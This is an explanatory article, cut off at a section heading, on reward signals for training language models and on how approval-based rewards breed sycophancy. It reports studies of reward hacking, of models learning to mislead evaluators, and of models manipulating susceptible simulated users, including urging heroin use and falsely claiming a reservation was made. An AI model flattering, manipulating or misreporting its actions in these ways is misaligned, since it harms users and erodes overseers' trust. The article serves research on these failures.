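# Sources of independent correctness signals for training AI models beyond user feedback

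## What is a correctness signal, and when is it independent?

A large language model is a program that writes text by giving a probability to every possible next word and choosing among them. Developers first train it to predict large quantities of existing text, then adjust it to give more useful answers. Much of this adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward measures approval, training can favor false answers, because people sometimes approve of them. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's stated or implied view even when the view is wrong.

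A correctness signal is a score that is higher, on average, for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Researchers have looked for such signals inside the model, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They have also looked outside it, in answer keys, software tests, documents, later events and expert judgement. All of these are sometimes wrong. Whether one of them can make up for the faults of user approval depends on how often it is wrong and on which answers it gets wrong.

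### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training cycle in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

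A widely used version of this cycle, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of it into four steps. The policy produces a group of G answers. A program or another model scores each answer. A formula then turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how far each answer stands above or below the group's average:

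$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The last step adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one answer in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the rewarded answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Because only differences within the group matter, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods use, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

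The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in this way. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required layout. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method reinforces answers that the policy already produces occasionally, and a better reward cannot remove this limit. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, a prompt on which the policy never produces a correct answer stays unsolved permanently.

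Many training runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The smaller the penalty's weight, β, the more strongly training optimises for the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward.

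### True reward and proxy reward

The *true reward*, $r^*$, is what the designer wants to reward. When the aim is accuracy, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a designer who cares about valid reasoning must count a right answer reached through faulty steps as a failure.

Training rarely has access to the true reward, so it uses a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured the two rewards separately on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer exactly. They trained models on the verdicts of a deliberately faulty checker and, at every step, also recorded how many answers a faultless checker would have accepted. Training pushes up the average score from the faulty checker,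 but the average from the faultless one may not rise with it. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward does not.

For a chat model, the most direct proxy is its users' behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists thumbs up and thumbs down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The team, at Meta, chose the heart-shaped "love" reaction, which about 0.1% of the model's messages receive, as a practical proxy for satisfaction. A later Meta project on social chat, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also recorded whether the user replied within ten minutes. *CharacterFlywheel* treats a thumbs-up as a sign of a "helpful or accurate response", but a single click can't distinguish helpfulness from accuracy.

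Clicks don't fully reveal which answers users prefer, and users can prefer an answer that is wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses the first problem. Copying, liking and sharing are signs of a preference that nobody observes directly, and a user who valued an answer may not click anything. Statistical correction can improve estimates of what users prefer, but it doesn't establish whether the answers they prefer are correct.

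Paid annotators supply a different proxy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and train the policy against its scores. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

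$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Annotators usually follow written guidelines that can include accuracy as a criterion, so their choices may track the truth more closely than a heart reaction does. But the data still records only which reply they preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two models were asked about the president of South Africa. One replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, gave its knowledge cutoff date and advised the reader to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second reply, which was correct at the time, but the comparison doesn't show whether they chose it for its correctness, length or courtesy.

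Han and colleagues see annotators' preferences as a poorer proxy than user reactions, because a model's users may want something other than what its developers' guidelines specify. That view is reasonable if the goal is user satisfaction. But both are only proxies for correctness, and a reward that reflects users' preferences more accurately does not necessarily reflect the facts more accurately.

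Correctness checks don't depend on what people prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called a *checker*, or in many papers a verifier, automatically tests whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a trusted solution, the *reference answer*. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues compared final answers in mathematics with known results and ran programs against test cases. They used preference-based reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. OpenAI also lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate questions that its rewards are based on. The GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

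### Error rates and J

A yes-or-no signal can fail in two ways. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a correct one. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that receive a reward and FN the share of correct answers that do not. A wrong answer then earns FP on average, and a correct answer earns 1 − FN. With $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward, a single line covers both cases:

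$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN})\, r^*$$

Setting $r^*$ to 0 leaves FP, and setting it to 1 leaves 1 − FN. The factor in brackets is J, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

J is also the share of correct answers that the signal accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for a coin toss, and negative when the signal accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

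Because GRPO compares answers within a group, J matters more than the overall level of approval. If a share c of the answers in a group is correct, the average expected reward is FP + J × c. Subtracting this average from an answer's own expected reward gives J × ($r^*$ − c). FP cancels because it is part of every answer's expected reward. A lenient rater who approves 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.05. A strict rater who approves 30% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones has a J of 0.28, which gives the policy far more to learn from. Rad and colleagues show that, when the formula also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ. They predict that the policy will improve when J is above zero, drift aimlessly when J is zero, and make more and more errors when J is below zero.

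### An invented example

The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. User approval can violate this assumption, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

A company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings, and its users approve 70% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The false positive rate (FP) is 0.60 and the false negative rate (FN) is 0.30, so J = 1 − FP − FN = 0.10, which makes approval a weak correctness signal. If half of the answers in a group are wrong, the standard deviation of the ratings (σ) is about 0.48 and correct answers have an average advantage about 0.21 higher than wrong ones, so training slowly moves the policy towards accuracy.

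Some of these users hold a false belief and ask about it. They approve 40% of the correct answers, which contradict them, and 65% of the wrong answers that agree with them. For these conversations, FP is 0.65, FN is 0.60 and J is −0.25. If half of the answers are again wrong, σ is about 0.50 and wrong answers lead correct ones by about 0.50. Training on these conversations therefore favours wrong answers more than twice as strongly as training favours correct answers overall.

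The company would not notice this in its averages. Suppose the believers make up a fifth of users, every wrong answer they receive agrees with them, and both groups get the same proportion of correct answers. Everyone else then has a J of about 0.19, and the overall figure is still 0.10. Collecting more ratings would not help, since a larger sample only measures the −0.25 more precisely. Because the policy's answers depend on the prompt, it can learn to be accurate for most users and to agree with those whose messages reveal a false belief.

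A signal that is to correct for user approval therefore has to meet two demands. It must carry information about correctness, which means a J above zero. Its errors must also not follow what pleases the user or what the model already believes, where a model's "belief" is simply an answer to which it gives high probability. Let u stand for how pleasing an answer is to the user and m for the probability that the policy gives it. The second demand is then

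$$P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^*, u, m) = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^*)$$

The equation means that among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, neither the user's pleasure nor the policy's confidence changes the chance of a reward. An *independent signal* meets both demands. A coin toss meets only the second, while the approval in the example meets only the first, and only on average. Real signals will satisfy the equation only roughly, but a developer with some trusted answers can test it by calculating J separately for questions on which users hold a false belief and for questions on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong.

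Independence in this sense is weaker than randomness. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true reward, it is unrelated to the question and the answer, and systematic if it depends on some feature of them. A checker that rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5" errs systematically, yet the error is unrelated to flattery or the policy's beliefs. A checker with systematic errors can therefore be independent and still do damage, because a policy can learn to trigger systematic false positives, whatever feature causes them.

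### Independent of the user, dependent on the model

Removing the user from the process satisfies only half of the second demand. In another invented case, a policy answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong result seven times and the correct one three times. The developer has no reference answer and rewards whichever result is most common. The seven wrong answers earn a reward and the three correct ones don't, so on this question FP and FN are both 1 and J is −1. On a question where most answers were correct, the same rule would reward every correct answer and no wrong ones, so J would be 1. No user's opinion affects J in either case, but its sign depends on which result the policy already tends to give.

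Majority voting is an *intrinsic reward*, meaning one computed only from the policy's own outputs or probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses a range of intrinsic rewards and concludes that, despite their different designs, they sharpen the model's initial distribution by concentrating probability on the answers it already favoured. This helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and reinforces its errors when it does not.

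A source that looks external can also depend on the model being trained. An answer key written by another language model may contain the same misconceptions as that model, especially if both learned from similar text. The table therefore sorts the candidate sources by where their information about correctness comes from.

| Origin of the information | Examples | Do the user's wishes affect the errors? | Do the model's beliefs affect the errors? |
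|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Confidence, majority votes, self-grading, classifiers that read its internal activations | Not directly, though earlier training on approval may have shaped the model | Yes |
| A program | Comparison with an answer key, software tests, proof checkers | No | Not usually, unless a model wrote the key or the tests |
| Written sources | Documents that support or contradict a claim | Little, if the search ignores the user's view | Sometimes, if a similar model selects and reads the documents |
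| Later events | Outcomes of forecasts, measurements, experiments | No, if someone fixes the question and the scoring rule in advance | No, on the same condition |
| Experts | Specialists' verdicts, grading criteria that specialists write | Less than user approval, though a pleasing style can sway experts too | Little, unless the experts rely on the model's own explanation |

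## Why does training on user feedback reward answers that are wrong but satisfying?

Before training on approval, a model's answers to a user with a false belief sometimes endorse the belief and sometimes correct it. The training makes the model more sycophantic if the endorsements tend to earn higher rewards than the corrections. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for an idealised form of RLHF and traces the difference in reward to the choices of the people who compared the answers. Evidence on how often the condition holds in practice comes from reward models, crowd workers, paid evaluators, simulated users and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew.

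### From higher rewards to more agreement

Consider a prompt that conveys a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $\pi_0$ be the model before this stage of training. With the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ included, training should maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The best policy has an exact formula:

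$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Shapira and colleagues, who write β for the inverse of the weight used here, derive from it how much the rate of agreement changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A,\, e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

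The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that endorsing answers have larger exponential factors, on average, than correcting ones. Everything on the right-hand side refers to the model before training, so a developer can estimate the direction of the change in advance by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them and sorting them by whether they endorse the belief.

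When β is large, and optimisation therefore weak, the exponential is close to a straight line. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_1$ is the average reward of endorsing answers and $\bar r_0$ that of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises whenever endorsement earns more on average.

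Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time, with a reward of 1 for endorsement and 0.5 for correction. At β = 1, the factors are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for endorsement and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for correction. The new endorsement rate is 0.3 × 2.72 divided by (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1.65), or about 41%. At β = 1/3, the factors are about 20.1 and 4.48, and the rate is about 66%. The straight-line approximation gives 40.5% and 61.5%, so it becomes less accurate as β falls and optimisation gets stronger.

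The effect also depends on how often the model endorses the belief at first. With the same rewards and β = 1/3, a model that starts at 1% reaches only about 4%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks.

Average rewards can be a poor guide to how a policy will change when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while endorsements get 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time, for an average of 0.5. At β = 5, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%, as the averages suggest. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, it rises from 30% to 71%. A reward model that favours corrections on average can still make a policy sycophantic if some kinds of flattery get very high rewards.

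### How the bias enters the reward

Optimisation amplifies a difference in reward but doesn't create it. In RLHF, the difference comes from the choices that annotators make between an endorsing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices by their average log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

The average is over pairs of answers from the starting model. If annotators' choices follow the logistic formula that reward models assume, and the reward model fits them perfectly, then B equals the gap in mean reward, $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$. The gap of 0.5 in the example means annotators choose the endorsing answer in about 62% of such pairs. This fairly mild preference more than doubles the rate of agreement at β = 1/3.

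Real choices may not follow the formula. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still positive if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.22, so a B of 0.5 is large enough.

B can be negative even when annotators choose endorsement over correction most of the time. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers each have a 60% chance of being chosen over a correction, while the other 10% are so crude that each has only a 1% chance. Endorsement wins about 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the log-odds formula gives heavy losses more weight than narrow wins.

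Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons annotators might favor answers that endorse the user's belief. A rater may like an answer that seems supportive of the user, even without sharing the belief. Or the rater may share the misconception and choose the answer that looks correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This matters for chatbots because the person who clicks thumbs up is normally the one who asked. A developer can instead give paid annotators prompts that somebody else wrote.

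### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in actual reward models by adding user pressure to factual questions from existing tests. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others they challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three publicly available reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the replies.

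The reward favoured the truth on most prompts, but replies that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40%. The share was similar for all three reward models. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in scores may reflect style, since instructions to support the user can also produce warmer or more assertive prose. Companies often use much larger reward models, so their percentages may differ.

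The second experiment used *best-of-N selection*, sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This was partly expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, although different language models wrote the answers for the two steps. After reinforcement learning, a model from the same starting point was also more sycophantic than before.

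### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

If training amplifies a gap in reward, a developer can prevent the amplification by removing the gap. On prompts that convey a false belief, Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every endorsing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked example, λ is 0.5 for any value of β. The reward for endorsement is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for correction, and the policy endorses the belief 30% of the time, as it did before training.

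Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that do not increase agreement, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, so it should disturb the other effects of training as little as possible. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a similar agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Even a perfect penalty of this kind only stops sycophancy from rising, and the original 30% remains.

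The penalty also requires a detector that recognises when an answer endorses the user's belief, including through tone or selective emphasis. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know which prompts convey a *false* belief, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Approval ratings can't establish whether a user's belief is false, so the penalty depends on an independent correctness signal and can't replace one.

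### Do people prefer convincing false answers?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the theory's assumption that annotators are biased by analysing 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the annotators also favoured truthful answers.

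In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to compare a persuasive sycophantic answer, the best of 4,096 attempts, with either a bare correction or a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

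Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. Sharma and colleagues expected their judgements to be more reliable because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. A chatbot's users can look things up, but those who hold the false belief have a motive the crowd workers lacked for liking the sycophantic answer.

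Optimising for Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. The covariance theorem is consistent with this difference, because a reward's effect depends on the answers the starting model gives. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

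### Does training make errors harder to spot?

Training may also change how well people can judge a model's answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate answers that a model gave before and after RLHF in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each case. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the evaluators approved.

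| Task | Reward during training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of these settings. With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, while the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. When half of the answers are correct, J is 1 minus twice the error rate, so the evaluators' J fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04, which is close to chance. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

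Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary RLHF would produce such results. They found that the code for the story task cut each story, typically thousands of words long, to its first few hundred words during training. As a result, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the policy rarely had enough information to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't tell which answers were correct, the policy could gain little reward except by arguing more persuasively.

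Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations. The criticism applies less to the programming task, where the code cut short only about a third of the prompts.

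Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is true of many chatbot users, who ask because they don't know the answer. But a model in ordinary use often has the information it needs, and the repeated experiment suggests that it may then get more reward by being right. The original percentages therefore apply to training in which neither the policy nor the rater can find the truth, and they are a poor estimate of what happens in RLHF generally.

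### When only a few users are susceptible

Chandna and colleagues limit their criticism to feedback from paid annotators, and accept that training on *user* feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated that kind of training, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each round they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

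The simulated users sometimes rewarded harmful or deceptive answers. In one conversation, the trained model encouraged a chef with a history of overdose to take a small amount of heroin before a critic's visit. In another, the model claimed to have reserved a table when the booking system had failed with an error message the user couldn't see. A user who believes the claim may give a thumbs up before discovering the mistake at the restaurant. Collecting feedback after users know the consequences would avoid that particular error.

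Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using a model judge to remove harmful conversations. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, and some models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

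The simulation shows that a model can learn a harmful pattern even when the pattern is uncommon, but not how many real people would reward such answers, because the researchers designed the users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a version of this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update flattered people, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

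The second explanation was more specific. Besides adding the reward based on users' ratings, OpenAI had changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together, according to a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, they weakened the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a reward reduces the influence of the others, so a signal that had favoured honest corrections may no longer outweigh users' approval.

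Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations also missed the problem. OpenAI went ahead because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new model. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added to the reward. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

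This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and thought each might have contributed, though it called this an early assessment.

### What user feedback is good for

Companies have good reasons to collect these ratings. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback costs the company nothing, can improve people's experience and helps a model adapt to individual needs. Users can also notice problems that an automatic checker misses. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but only the user may know that it solves the wrong problem or fails on their own computer. Comparing an explanation with an answer key also won't reveal that a user can't follow it, which can make even a correct explanation useless to them.

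Negative ratings are especially useful for finding such failures. OpenAI considers the thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The cause may be a factual error, a misunderstood request or an unwelcome truth. In the earlier invented example, if half of the answers are wrong, 57% of all users' thumbs-down ratings fall on wrong answers, but only 37% of those from users with a false belief do. A developer who investigates answers with a thumbs-down would find real errors in both groups, but automatically penalising those answers would mostly punish correct ones among users with a false belief.

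## Can a model's confidence or agreement with itself serve as a reward for accuracy?

Without an answer key or user approval they trust, developers can still measure a model's confidence in an answer and how often it reaches the same answer across repeated attempts. Both measures often track correctness in mathematics, and neither requires anyone to check answers, so several teams have used them as the only reward in training. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes as much as it does when training with correct answers, but in most of the longer runs it then falls.

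### Rewards for confidence and rewards for agreement

Language models choose among *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over all possible tokens at position t, $y_t$ the token it picks, T the number of tokens in the answer, and U the uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. *Certainty rewards* measure how concentrated the model's distributions are. *Majority-vote rewards* instead compare the final results of N answers to the same question.

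| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Distributions far from uniform |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Few plausible tokens at each position |
| Trajectory entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t(y_t)$ | Picking tokens that were likely |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Picking likely tokens, and fewer of them |
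| Majority vote | 1 if the result is the most common of the N, otherwise 0 | Agreeing with the other answers |

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. H is the entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, which is zero when a single token has all the probability. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if all four are equally likely and about 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The entropy is the same whether the most likely token completes a true statement or a false one.

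The "majority" in such a vote can be far fewer than half of the answers. The method needs results that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics problems that end in a number. It is harder to apply to software because two equivalent programs can look very different (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*).

### How a wrong majority can give mostly right rewards

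Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced majority voting as a training reward in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). They found that early in training on difficult competition problems, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right.

When a model's answers are rewarded for matching its most common result, most of the rewards can be right even if that result is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Two answers give the same wrong result, one is correct, and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. The two matching answers are wrongly rewarded and the correct answer wrongly gets nothing, but the other seven rightly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right. In general, when the most common result is wrong and has a share q of the answers, and the correct result has a share c, the share of right rewards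 is 1 − q − c, which is high when the model's answers are scattered.

However, a high share of right rewards doesn't mean that the reward favours correct answers. In the example, the false positive rate is 2/9 and the false negative rate is 1, so J is about −0.22. GRPO gives the two matching wrong answers an advantage of 2, while the correct answer and the seven scattered mistakes each get −0.5. On such a question, training can only move the model away from the correct answer. TTRL can still raise accuracy overall, through questions on which the majority is right and through habits that carry over between questions.

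The share of correct rewards also falls as the model's answers converge. If the model settled on its first majority answer to every question, and 37% of those answers were correct, only 37% of the rewards would be correct by the end.

### The sharpening result, step by step

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by He, Zuo and colleagues, contains a proof of where this process leads. The proof uses the formula given earlier for the best policy, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ for each answer. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for answers that match the majority and 1 for all others. If the majority result has probability p before the update, its probability afterwards is

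$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Because $e^{1/\beta}$ is greater than 1, p′ is always greater than p. In the next round, the same result wins the vote by a larger margin, and the formula applies again.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 25%. At β = 1, three optimal updates have the following effect.

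| | Wrong majority result | Correct result | Other wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After two updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After three updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The correct result started only five points behind, but it gets the same reward as any other losing result. The probabilities of the two losing results fall in proportion, so their ratio stays at 35 to 25. If the correct result had started at 40%, the same updates would have raised it to 93%.

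He and colleagues prove that the majority result's probability converges to 1 if the same result wins every vote, which is plausible when N is large, and if each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. When every update reaches the optimum, the total probability of all other results is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or about 0.37 at β = 1. Real updates cover only part of the distance, so convergence takes longer. An appendix extends the analysis to certainty rewards.

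The proof also resets the penalty's reference point to the current policy in each round. If the reference point were always the original model, the optimum in the example would stay at 64%. A fixed reference point may offer little protection in practice, because developers often choose a very small β. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a default of 0.005. With a majority-vote reward, the factor would then be $e^{200}$, large enough to overwhelm almost any starting probability.

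To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, taking 1,024 answers per vote. The most common result stayed the same throughout, growing from between 7% and 15% of the answers to more than 98% after 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used eight answers per vote. With that few, the correct result in the example would beat the wrong one in more than a third of votes, provided the other mistakes were scattered. Chance can therefore decide the vote when the two results are almost equally common, but it can't be relied on to help a correct result that the model rarely gives.

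### Why accuracy can fall after rising

The theorem alone doesn't predict a fall in accuracy. If the model settles on its first majority answer to every question, it ends up correct wherever that answer was correct. Its accuracy would then level off at that of the initial majority vote, which is often higher than that of a single answer. A fall needs a further cause, such as updates for one question changing the answers to others. In an extreme case, He and colleagues held one vote per question fixed for 1,024 questions and made 1,024 updates. The model came to agree with all the votes, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero.

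Certainty rewards can also fail by promoting a rare mistake that the model makes with great confidence, rather than its most common answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, using a small constructed model. It gives a wrong answer with low certainty 80% of the time, a correct answer with medium certainty 19% of the time, and a wrong answer with high certainty 1% of the time. Rewarding certainty first moves probability away from the low-certainty answer, and the correct one rises to about 52%. Then the high-certainty answer overtakes it, and the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero while average certainty keeps rising. The example proves only that such a sequence is possible.

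### What happened in longer training

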